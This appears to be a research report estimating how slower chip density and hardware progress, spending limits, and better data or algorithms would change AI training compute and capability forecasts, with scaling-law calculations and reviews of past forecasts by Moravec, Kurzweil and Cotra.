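The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, as the press reported them in 2025. In these projections, spending grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. With this slowdown, the model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because developers reach them later, after more years of slow growth.

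This delay comes entirely from slower growth in spending, not from Moore's law, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that operations per dollar keep improving at the rate of 2018 to 2025. A further slowdown in hardware progress would lengthen the delay.

There is also some evidence in the data that extra compute helps less at larger scales. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, their projected delays became longer. The delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

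### Faster growth since 2024

The model is based on the finding that the horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. However, METR also found that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024. Ho and colleagues' combined scale of capability similarly rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Their method is not very reliable, since it detected a speed-up in 38% of simulated cases that contained none. But two different measures show the speed-up, so it is probably real.

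Compute did not grow fast enough to explain a horizon that doubles every four months. Over the whole period, OpenAI's research compute and its horizon grew at almost the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year. Doubling every four months means growing 8-fold a year, so under the model, research compute should also have grown about 8-fold a year. OpenAI's total computing power grew only 4.1-fold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, which would predict a doubling time of about six months.

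Reasoning models are the most likely explanation for the rest. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. With θ at 0.454, that lengthens the horizon 2.8-fold, enough to account for about a year and a half of doubling every four months instead of every six. The model describes steady improvement, and a single large invention can push progress well above its prediction for a while. The model could still be right about the long run, but the period since 2024 is evidence that algorithmic progress can sometimes speed up without a matching increase in compute.

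A lasting change would also alter the forecast. If capability keeps rising at its recent average rate, Ho and colleagues expect a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range of under 3 weeks to 30 weeks. At that pace, the horizon would reach one month in early 2028, before OpenAI's compute growth slows much, so that milestone would hardly be delayed. Only the milestones for longer tasks would arrive late.

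### Software progress on fixed hardware

Whitfill and colleagues rule out from the start the possibility that AI systems take over the research and rapidly improve software on existing computers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if this can happen, hardware constraints would be irrelevant to AI becoming extremely powerful very quickly. In that case, neither denser chips nor larger budgets would be needed.

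The argument relies on a feedback loop. Suppose AI systems do all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Whether this accelerates depends on the returns to research, r. Doubling the total research ever done multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Each further doubling takes twice as much research, but 2^r times as many researchers are now doing it, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

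2 / 2^r = 2^(1−r)

If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 29% less time than the one before and progress accelerates, whereas if r is 0.7, each takes 23% more time and progress slows.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Whitfill and colleagues, who write r as λ/β, use 0.95. Epoch AI notes that many of the estimates assume efficiency grew only 3-fold a year. If it actually grew 10-fold, the same amount of research achieved about twice as much on a log scale, and r would be about 2. But if part of the measured progress came from larger training runs instead of research, r is lower than estimated.

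If research needs compute for experiments as well as labour, r must be higher for progress to accelerate. With compute fixed and labour given weight α, r must exceed 1/α. That threshold is 1.5 if labour's weight is two thirds and 3 if it is one third, so an r of 2 would be enough only in the first case. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. With the near-zero elasticity from one of Whitfill and Wu's specifications, no value of r would keep progress accelerating for long, whereas with an elasticity of 2.58 the shortage of compute would matter much less.

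AI researchers might get around the computing bottleneck by finding methods that help a lot at every scale, or designs that do poorly in small tests but excel in large ones, although people have already had strong incentives to find both. They might also improve models through better training material, which may depend less on scale. An Epoch AI author thinks bottlenecks will probably be strong, but still gives roughly a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold software gain in one year. That chance is too large to dismiss, though nobody should plan on algorithms replacing hardware.

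### Progress with a tenth of the compute

An informal analysis from July 2026 estimates the extent to which better software could offset a sudden loss of computing power. It compares a leading developer whose compute and staff stop growing with one whose compute also falls to a tenth. The cut applies equally to experiments, automated researchers and training. In the median simulation, the second developer takes about six times as long to move from one capability level to the next, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

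The cut would cause no delay if software could fully replace computing power, and progress would take ten times as long if software could not help at all. A sixfold delay means software makes up for about 22% of the loss on a log scale.

The calculation treats capability as effective compute that a developer accumulates over time. The cut reduces what the developer adds each month, but it does not erase the training already done. Progress falls to a tenth at first and then partly recovers, because software keeps improving while the developer is slowly accumulating compute. By the time it reaches a given level of capability, it has better software than the faster developer had at that level. But better software is also harder to improve further. The slowdown comes to

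N = (q × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

where q is how much the cut slows research directly and β is again how quickly ideas become harder to find. If q were 3.6 and β were 1, for example, N would be √36, or 6. When ideas run out very quickly, N approaches 10, and when they hardly run out at all, it approaches q.

The result depends on how much research relies on experiments, which is estimated from a poll of AI researchers. The result may also be too optimistic, because it assumes the developer never has to train a new model from scratch. If the cut came two years before AI could automate coding, when human researchers still matter more, the delay would be about fivefold.

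Losing nine tenths of one's computers is a much more abrupt change than a stall in chip technology. If price-performance stopped growing entirely, a developer with a fixed budget would take almost six years to fall to a tenth of the computing power it would otherwise have bought. If it lost only the 8% a year that comes from density, that would take 30 years.

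## How far better data can replace computing power

Training on more data takes more computing power, because the model has to process all of it. Better data can reduce that need, in some experiments several-fold. But developers often make better data by running other models, which also takes computing power, so the total saving is smaller. When text runs short, developers use extra computing power to learn more from the text they have.

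Existing estimates of algorithmic efficiency already include some of the gains from better data, so adding the two together would count those gains twice.

### More text needs more compute

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (piece of text), so with N parameters and D tokens,

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Doubling the text used to train a given model doubles the compute needed, so a developer whose computing power has stopped growing can't use more text without shrinking the model.

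In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models to find the best balance between parameters and training tokens. They concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, so a model ten times as large should be trained on ten times as much text, which takes a hundred times the compute. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which used roughly the same compute but had four times as many parameters and about a fifth as much training text. More text helped because earlier developers had made their models too large for the amount of text they used, and correcting that mistake brings a gain only once.

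In economic terms, parameters and text are complements. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, use Hoffmann and colleagues' results to calculate an elasticity of substitution between the two of about 0.76. Because this is below 1, more text can improve a model of fixed size only up to a limit.

### A tenfold cut in compute

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss, with a floor, a term for model size and a term for text. Their published constants describe the data poorly, partly because of rounding and partly because their fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from a published chart and obtained a better fit:

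loss = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.3478 + 2,085 / D^0.3658

For Chinchilla this gives 1.817 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974. Suppose the developer had only a tenth of the compute. It could train a smaller model, use less text, or do some of both. To restore the original loss, it would need better text, in the sense that each token teaches the model as much as several ordinary ones:

| What the developer cuts | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Improvement in text that restores 1.974 |
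|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size only | 7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.074 | none is enough |
| Both equally | 22 billion | 443 billion | 2.053 | 25-fold |
| Text only | 70 billion | 140 billion | 2.073 | 10-fold |

With ordinary text, cutting the model and the text equally does the least damage. A developer that can get better text should instead keep the model at full size and cut only the text. A tenth as much text that is ten times as useful then gives exactly the original loss, whatever the constants are. The other two answers depend heavily on the constants, and would be about 76-fold and 10-fold with Hoffmann and colleagues' own unrounded figures.

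The formula also predicts poorly when extrapolated to much larger training runs, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026). It implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models, but *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that larger models gain more. That is another reason to keep the model large and improve the text.

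Training a smaller model on more text can save computing power once the model is in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers deliberately train small models on far more than the usual 20 tokens per parameter for this reason. By the refitted formula, a model half Chinchilla's size would reach the same loss with 2.6 times as much text. Training would take 30% more compute, but each answer would take half as much. The formula also implies that a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not match Chinchilla with any amount of text.

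### Cleaner text

Developers filter web text to remove junk and duplicates. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) tested how much text quality matters by deliberately adding noise to training text. They trained models on translation and on ordinary English, using three amounts of text and seven levels of noise. The loss rose predictably with the noise, and they conclude that cleaner text can substantially reduce the model size, and hence the compute, needed for a given result.

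Their analysis also suggests a limit to what cleaning data can gain. In the simplest case, the useful amount of text is proportional to the share that is undamaged. Cleaning up text that was half noise would then double the useful amount, and a tenfold gain would require the original to be 90% noise. In the experiments, the useful amount fell more slowly than the quality, so cleaning would gain even less. But real filtering also selects the most informative documents, and adding random noise doesn't test that.

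Strict filtering also leaves less text. A developer with a small compute budget can train on only the best tenth of the web, but one with a large budget soon has to repeat that tenth or accept worse text. Subramanyam and colleagues cite Goyal and colleagues, who showed that the value of filtering depends on the compute budget for this reason. The largest developers, who would most need to replace lost hardware gains, therefore have the least room to be selective.

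Deduplication probably saves little compute when a document appears only twice, since models learn almost as much from a second reading as from new text. It saves more when a document appears hundreds of times, because the later copies take as much compute to process as the first and the model learns very little from them.

### Rewritten text

Developers can have a model rewrite poor text instead of discarding it. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison of this kind, with more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote web pages, either in clear, encyclopedia-like English or as questions and answers. Kang and colleagues then trained new models on the original pages, the rewritten ones, and mixtures of the two.

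With larger amounts of data, a mix of one-third rewritten and two-thirds original text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than the original text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than the original. Textbook chapters that the model composed from keywords or outlines did noticeably worse when used alone.

Counting the compute needed for rewriting reduces the saving. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If the rewritten page is as long as the original, a 7-billion-parameter model reads one token for each one it writes, which takes 28 billion operations per rewritten token. Only a third of the mixture is rewritten, so this adds 9.3 billion operations per training token. Training a 1-billion-parameter model takes 6 billion operations per token, so rewriting and training together take about 2.6 times as much compute as training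 alone. This shrinks the 5- to 10-fold saving to between 2- and 4-fold.

For a 70-billion-parameter model, rewriting would add only about 2% to the computation needed for training. Developers can also reuse the rewritten text, and they don't need a large model to produce it, since Kang and colleagues found that text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no better than text from an 8-billion-parameter one. But their fitted curves also suggest that rewritten text helps large models less than small ones, so the saving may be smaller for the models where rewriting adds the smallest share of computation.

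Their comparison also used unfiltered web pages, so filtering alone might have produced some of the gain. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) partly answer this objection. They generated more than a trillion tokens in controlled tests and found that text rewritten as tables, mathematics problems, tutorials or lists of common questions consistently beat carefully selected web text. They also cut the cost of generation by up to 30 times. Rewriting therefore seems to provide a benefit that filtering doesn't, though beating selected text is a weaker result than a tenfold saving.

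A fivefold saving in computing power from rewriting training text would make up for about 21 years of lost growth in chip density at 8% a year, or four years of lost growth in price-performance from all sources. This holds only if developers would not have rewritten their text anyway. They probably would have, because rewriting is cheap and already common. In that case, it speeds up progress with or without denser chips but doesn't replace them.

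### Learning from a larger model

In the most direct form of distillation, a small "student" model learns to copy the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities give the student more information than the text alone, which contains only the token that came next.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared distillation with ordinary training, using student and teacher models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. Distillation was more efficient only if the student's training budget stayed below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough text or compute, ordinary training did at least as well. A better teacher could produce a worse student if the gap between their abilities was too large.

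Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation saves computing power if the teacher model already exists or will have other uses, but that a developer who wants one small model and has no teacher is better off training it in the ordinary way.

Even an existing teacher adds computation. An 8-billion-parameter teacher takes 16 billion operations to process each token, while training a 1-billion-parameter student on it takes 6 billion. The total is 3.7 times that of ordinary training, so using the teacher saves computation only if the student needs less than about a quarter as many tokens. Developers can reduce the computation per student by storing the teacher's outputs and using them for several students.

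Epoch AI estimates that a developer behind the frontier may need several times less computing power if it copies a stronger model, but a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. It can distill its own large models into cheaper products, but it has to train the large models first.

### When text runs short

The supply of text grows much more slowly than computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows about 3% a year, while the compute developers use to train on it grows 4-fold. If parameters and text grow in proportion, a 4-fold increase in compute each year requires twice as much text each year.

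The largest models of 2024 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size needs 32 trillion tokens, close to the 36 trillion that the developers of Qwen 3 reported using in 2025. If training compute keeps growing 5-fold a year and all of it is spent training on text, a frontier run would need about 240 trillion tokens by 2027. That is roughly the estimated size of Common Crawl's public archive of web pages up to 2022, before any filtering. Developers now spend part of their compute on other kinds of training, so they should run short of text somewhat later.

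The simplest response is to train on the same text several times. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much this helps by training models of five sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, for 1 to 16 passes. They compared each run with models of the same size trained only on new text. A token on the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell with each further pass, reaching half that of a new token after about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and after about ten at 300.

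At that halfway point, a model trained for 5.3 passes over the same text learns as much as it would from 1 + 4.3 × 0.5 = 3.15 passes' worth of new text. A developer short of text therefore needs 5.3 / 3.15 = 1.7 times as much compute to get the same result as one with enough new text.

Repeating text eventually stops helping. With half a billion tokens of text, Chai and Xiong's fitted formula gives the lowest loss for a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes over the text. A larger model or more passes would increase the loss, because the model would start to memorize the text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. That run uses about 40 times as much compute as a single pass with a model of the ideal size for one pass. If the same ratio held for frontier models, repetition would let training compute keep growing 5-fold a year for another 2.3 years without new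 text. This is a rough guide at best, because the largest model used to fit the formula had only 361 million parameters.

Kim and colleagues tried to get past this limit by asking how good a model could become with only 200 million tokens and as much compute as it could use. With standard methods, the loss eventually rose, as expected. One remedy was much stronger weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero and so makes memorizing harder. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss kept falling as the models grew.

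Kim and colleagues gained more from ensembles, groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Each model seems to learn different patterns from the same text. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match larger ensembles of larger models. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) likewise treats ensembles as a way to use more compute on fixed text without this memorization.

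Training one of those 300-million-parameter models for its 16 passes takes about 480 times as much compute as a single pass with a model of the usual size for that much text. An ensemble of three takes about 1,440 times as much. The 5.17-fold figure is an estimate for unlimited compute. Kim and colleagues' curves suggest that the gain persists with more text, but 32 trillion tokens is 160,000 times the amount they started from. The compute needed to run an ensemble is easier to reduce. Kim and colleagues distilled eight models into one of 300 million parameters and kept 83% of the improvement.

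A developer short of text therefore needs more hardware to reach a given result, so it gains more from cheaper computing. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) similarly concludes that as text becomes more expensive, the best plan is to use less of it and make more passes over it.

In Hao and Merrill's economic model, by contrast, the most profitable training budget falls as hardware improves if the amount of training text is fixed, because the firm trains the same model for less money. But they assume that extra compute is useless without extra text, which the results with ensembles contradict. Their conclusion would become more realistic if developers exhausted such methods, since cheaper hardware would then cut costs without producing better models.

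### Data made by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training examples. A developer gives it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known solutions or coding tasks with tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. People still have to supply the problems and a reliable way to check the answers, which is much easier in mathematics and programming than in most other work.

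The computing cost depends on how often the model succeeds. Writing an attempt takes two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes six. If the developer keeps only the successful attempts, which are as long as the failed ones, the cost of a useful token is

operations per parameter = 2 / success rate + 6

| Success rate | Operations per parameter | Cost compared with reading ordinary text |
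|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 26 | 4.3 times |
| 1% | 206 | 34 times |

Training methods used in practice also learn from failures, so the table somewhat overstates how much compute hard problems take. But a model learns little from problems it always solves, so developers have to keep moving to harder ones as it improves. Reinforcement learning can make up for a shortage of text only by using more compute.

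There may also be a limit to what a model can learn from its own attempts. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models often solved more problems before this kind of training than after it if they had enough attempts at each problem, between 8 and 400 depending on the test. This suggests that the training mainly made the models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. But the training runs lasted only a few hundred steps, and much longer ones could teach a model to do new things.

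Once one developer's model has produced good solutions, other developers can train their models on them with little computing power, because they don't have to repeat the first developer's failed attempts.

Reinforcement learning also depends heavily on memory, the part of the hardware that is hardest to improve, because the model has to write so much. By Dan Fu's figures, chips often work less than half as fast when running a model as when training one. At those rates, the two operations spent writing a token take at least as much chip time as the four spent learning from it. A developer that relies on data generated by its own models therefore needs more high-bandwidth memory.

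## What removing Moore's law would change

If transistor density stopped improving now, growth in training compute would fall by at most about 18%, measured in logarithms, while AI companies kept raising their budgets. Once budgets levelled off, the loss would be up to two thirds of the remaining growth. These figures assume that density improves AI chips by 25% a year, based on an informal estimate that 70% of chip gains at constant precision come from density. At the recent pace of 8% a year, the losses would be 6% and 23%.

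The growth rates come from published work, but the calculations that combine them are this report's own and assume that each driver would continue at the same rate even if the others changed.

### Growth during and after the spending boom

In *Slowdown After 2028*, the largest training systems get 3.55 times faster each year, and price-performance improves 1.4-fold. Spending therefore has to supply the other factor of 2.54. A density freeze divides total growth by 1.25:

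spending rising: 3.55 / 1.25 = 2.84

spending flat: 1.4 / 1.25 = 1.12

A hardware freeze, in which a dollar buys the same number of operations every year, divides it by 1.4 instead.

| | Growth while spending rises | Doubling time | Growth with spending flat | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | × 3.55 | 6.6 months | × 1.4 | 2.1 years |
| Density freeze | × 2.84 | 8 months | × 1.12 | 6.1 years |
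| Hardware freeze | × 2.54 | 9 months | none | never |

Freezing density would remove the same factor of 1.25 a year in both periods. While budgets are rising, that factor accounts for 18% of log growth, and freezing all hardware progress would remove 27%. With flat budgets, density accounts for 66% of log growth and hardware as a whole accounts for all of it.

### Training compute in 2030, 2035 and 2040

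Suppose that a freeze begins in 2026, and that spending on the largest training system rises until 2029 and then stays flat. The speed of that system, as a multiple of its speed in 2026, would be:

| | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 63 | 337 | 1,812 |
| Density freeze | 26 | 45 | 80 |
| Hardware freeze | 16 | 16 | 16 |

By 2040, the density freeze leaves developers with about 1/23 of the computing power they would otherwise have had, and the hardware freeze leaves them with 1/111.

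This scenario assumes a generous boom in spending. A 16-fold rise in three years would take the cost of a training system from about $25 billion to about $400 billion, and *Slowdown After 2028* calls even $140 billion in 2028 borderline plausible. If budgets levelled off a year earlier, every number in the table would be 2.5 times smaller, but the ratios between the rows would stay the same.

Freezing density delays a target much longer if developers don't reach it before their budgets stop growing. A system 20 times as fast as the 2026 one arrives after 2.4 years without a freeze and 2.9 years with one. For a system 40 times as fast, the freeze extends the wait from 2.9 years to 7.9. The delay grows from six months to five years because developers working with frozen density are still short of the 40-fold target when their budgets stop growing. If the deadline is 2030, density is therefore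 necessary for the 40-fold target but only a contributing driver for the 20-fold one.

Completely flat spending is an extreme assumption, and relaxing it shortens the delay. If budgets grew 10% a year after 2029, the density freeze would delay the 40-fold target by 2.8 years instead of five. In a hardware freeze, the same growth would let developers reach the 20-fold target after about five years, which they would never do with flat budgets. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* considers chip production instead of spending, and guesses that it could grow about 1.3-fold a year over the longer run, with hardware efficiency growing 1.2-fold. At those rates, computing supply would still grow 1.3-fold a year in a hardware freeze, provided someone paid for the extra chips.

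Longer-lasting chips would also soften the blow. Owners replace working chips mainly because better ones come along. Epoch AI built this into a forecasting model in 2023, with the formula

years of use = 1.2 / (r + 0.1)

where r is the yearly growth in chip speed. At 40% growth, owners keep a chip for 2.4 years. At 12%, they keep it for 5.5 years, and with no growth at all, for 12. Each chip then does 2.3 times as much work over its life in a density freeze, and five times as much in a hardware freeze. That is a one-time gain, worth nearly four years of lost density growth in the first case and nearly five years of lost price-performance growth in the second. The formula is a modelling assumption, and chips that run constantly may not last 12 years. An owner would also need enough power and space to keep all the old chips running.

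### How much depends on the density figure

The 1.25-fold figure describes the past better than the present. Between 2020 and 2025, TSMC's logic became denser by about 13% a year, and its typical mixed chip by about 8%. If rising wafer prices cancel most of the benefit, developers might gain only about 2% a year from density.

| Yearly gain from density | Growth while spending rises | Growth with spending flat | Log growth lost with spending flat | Computing power lost by 2040 |
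|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | × 2.84 | × 1.12 | 66% | 96% |
| 13% | × 3.14 | × 1.24 | 36% | 82% |
| 8% | × 3.29 | × 1.30 | 23% | 66% |
| 2% | × 3.48 | × 1.37 | 6% | 24% |

The 8% row is probably closest to current conditions. The 2% row is too low for now because silicon makes up only a few per cent of an AI chip's price. It would become more realistic if competition reduced Nvidia's margin, making silicon a larger part of the price.

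If density contributes only 8%, other sources must supply the remaining 1.30-fold a year, and those gains may not last. Epoch AI's 2023 model capped further gains from specialised design at 250-fold, which would last 21 years at that rate. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's limit for neural-network chips was only 2.1- to 3.4-fold, which would last three to five years. If design gains ran out, price-performance would grow only as fast as density, and would stop growing if density did. Density may therefore matter more later than it does now.

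### Time horizons

The length of task that AI agents can complete has recently doubled about every four months. Whitfill and colleagues argue that its growth is proportional to the growth of research compute, so losing 18% of that growth would lengthen the doubling time to

4 / (1 − 0.18) = 4.9 months

This treats the largest training systems as a stand-in for all research compute. The other cases work the same way:

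| | Doubling time while spending rises | Doubling time with spending flat |
|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 4 months | 15 months |
| Density freeze, 8% a year | 4.3 months | 20 months |
| Density freeze, 25% a year | 4.9 months | 45 months |
| Hardware freeze | 5.4 months | no steady doubling |

A tenfold longer horizon takes 3.3 doublings. During the boom, that would take 13 months without a density freeze and 16 months with the larger one. With flat budgets, it would take about four years without a freeze and 12 years with the larger one. Flat budgets alone would slow progress more than either freeze would during the boom.

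The rule assumes that the horizon follows a power law in effective compute, that training and experiments each use a constant share of research compute, and that algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute. If some of the recent four-month doubling came from inventions that needed no extra compute, the freezes would slow progress less than the table shows.

The rule also gives long-run growth rates, and algorithmic progress takes time to settle at a new rate. Whitfill and colleagues say that this adjustment has a half-life of months, because compute grows so quickly. In the simplest version of their model, with λ equal to 1, the half-life equals the doubling time of compute. That is under seven months during the boom, but it would be two years with flat spending and six years if density froze as well. The rule would therefore exaggerate the slowdown in the first years. A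 commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* similarly expects that if compute growth slows sharply by 2029, progress will not be obviously slower until about 2031 or 2032.

### If density had stopped in 2012

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100 chips, a 2020 design made on a 7 nm process. If density had stopped improving at 28 nm in 2012, chips would have missed eight years of growth at 1.25-fold a year, a factor of 6. (TSMC's claimed threefold gain from 16 nm to 7 nm fits this, if the step from 28 nm to 16 nm brought another factor of two.)

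If designers had still made all their other improvements, and speed were proportional to the number of transistors, OpenAI would have needed about 144,000 chips.

The H100 systems of 2024 cost about $45,000 for each 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 1.4-fold annual growth in price-performance, the same speed would have cost about $88,000 two years earlier. GPT-4's chips had a combined speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the system would have cost roughly $0.6 billion. If a density freeze in 2012 had made it six times as expensive, it would have cost $3.8 billion, slightly less than the $4 billion to $5 billion that the largest systems cost in 2024. The freeze would therefore have delayed GPT-4 by about two years.

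Even that may overstate the cost. If the cost per transistor stopped falling at 28 nm, the silicon for 144,000 old-style chips would have cost about as much as the silicon for 24,000 A100s. The extra money would have gone to packaging, networks and buildings.

Power would not have been a serious obstacle either. At the efficiency of OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2023, GPT-4's chips would draw about 14 megawatts. Shrinking transistors sixfold in area at constant voltage cuts the energy of each switching event by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, so the 28 nm version would have needed about 35 megawatts. xAI's Colossus needed around 300 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The 28 nm version would have needed more than 35 megawatts if its transistors had also lacked other improvements, but it would still have been feasible.

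### If density had stopped in 1990

A freeze in 1990, by contrast, would have made GPT-4 unaffordable. The number of transistors on leading chips rose about 30-million-fold in 50 years, but chips also became much larger, so density rose by somewhat less than a factor of a million. At that average rate, density rose about 3,000-fold in the 30 years between 1990 and the A100. Without that gain, training GPT-4 would have taken 72 million chips and cost about $1.9 trillion, some 400 times as much as the largest systems of 2024. The actual density gain between two particular chips could easily be three times larger or smaller, but even a third of that cost, about $600 billion, would have been far out of reach.

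The system would have needed at least 0.8 gigawatts. That minimum assumes engineers could have lowered voltages without shrinking transistors. In Dennard's scheme, voltages fell as transistors shrank. If that scheme had held exactly until 2005, the freeze would have raised the requirement to about 43 gigawatts, comparable to what all AI computing worldwide draws now.

With a 2024 budget and chips at 1990 transistor density, a developer could have done a training run of about 6 × 10²² operations. That is a little over half of GPT-3's total, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on an earlier AI forecast, puts at roughly 10²³. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so density growth since 1990 was necessary for a training run of that size by 2026.

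The calculation probably understates the damage, because it assumes nothing else would have changed. Without cheaper and faster chips, there would have been far fewer personal computers and no smartphones, and people would have written much less of the online text that GPT-4 learned from. There would also have been no large graphics-chip industry whose products AI developers could adopt.

From 1960 to 1990, computers improved greatly but AI programs got no more computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, calls this period "the long stall". AI researchers used machines costing $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s and $10,000 in the late 1980s. Computing per dollar rose roughly a thousandfold, but budgets fell by about as much, so AI programs stayed at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS), which Moravec compares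 to the brainpower of an insect.

If hardware had not improved during those decades, a researcher with a $10,000 machine would have had a thousandth of that computing power. But researchers might not have accepted such cheap machines, since workstations appealed to them partly because they could do what supercomputers used to do. The number of AI computers rose greatly while their price fell, so the field as a whole gained computing power.

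### Forecasts based on the price of a brain-sized computer

Some of the best-known forecasts of human-level AI depend almost entirely on when a computer as powerful as a brain becomes cheap. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the power required from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

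1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to reach that in the 2020s, and he named miniaturisation as the main source of progress.

His dates moved a great deal over the years, as Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts:

| Time of forecast | Operations a second | Who pays | Expected date |
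|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | an Apollo-scale project costing billions | mid-1980s |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | the buyer of a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| By 2004 | 10¹⁴ | the buyer of a $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

The required power rose a hundredfold, but the budget changed most, falling by a factor of more than a million. In 1998, Moravec thought the biggest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of a human mind and would be powerful enough in ten years. He set his date later because nobody would use a $20 million machine to do what a person can do cheaply. OpenAI's 2026 training system costs more than a thousand times as much as that machine.

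As a forecast of hardware prices, his estimate has held up well. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second and cost $26,000 in 2025, so $1,000 bought about 4 × 10¹³, or 40% of the target. At 1.4-fold a year, it would buy all of it by 2028. (The match is loose, because a 16-bit operation is not the same as a general-purpose instruction, and a working computer needs more than the chip.)

Moravec's date depends heavily on density. A personal computer ran at a little over 100 MIPS in 1997, so his target required almost a millionfold gain. That takes 41 years at 1.4-fold a year and 122 years at 1.12-fold, so freezing density in 1998 would move such a forecast from about 2039 to 2120. The actual gain came sooner than 2039 because AI moved to graphics chips and shorter number formats.

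In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) made a similar forecast but drew the opposite conclusion about Moore's law. He estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. He also expected Moore's law to end by 2019. In his view, integrated circuits were only the fifth technology to drive the growth of computing, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and a sixth, probably three-dimensional circuits, would replace them.

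On Kurzweil's theory, transistor density is a redundant driver, so a density freeze would not delay his predicted dates, but a freeze in all hardware progress would invalidate them. He argues that growth itself speeds up because better computers help engineers design the next ones and rising spending adds to the effect. He thought the doubling time had already fallen from three years to one.

The evidence since 2001 supports only part of this. Better chip design and shorter number formats made up for some of the lost density growth, so price-performance kept growing, but its growth did not speed up. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, so $1,000 bought a 600th of Kurzweil's target for that year, or a 150th if one counts 8-bit operations and sparsity. If price-performance grows 1.4-fold a year, the larger gap will close in 2042.

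Kurzweil also called sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level AI, because the software matters as well. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser in the 1970s, believed that existing computers were powerful enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Anyone who held McCarthy's view would not change their forecast if Moore's law ended.

### Cotra's forecast and later models

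Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) was the first prominent forecast to treat hardware prices, spending and algorithms as separate drivers. TAI stands for transformative AI, which means AI with an impact at least as great as the Industrial Revolution. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. Her central estimates range from 10²⁸ operations, based on what a brain does up to the age of 32, to 10⁴¹, based on all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She then estimated when developers could afford each amount, using these assumptions:

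- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold fall.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's economic output.
- Algorithms become twice as efficient every two to three years, up to a limit.

Her results put the median at 2052, and she rounded this to 2050.

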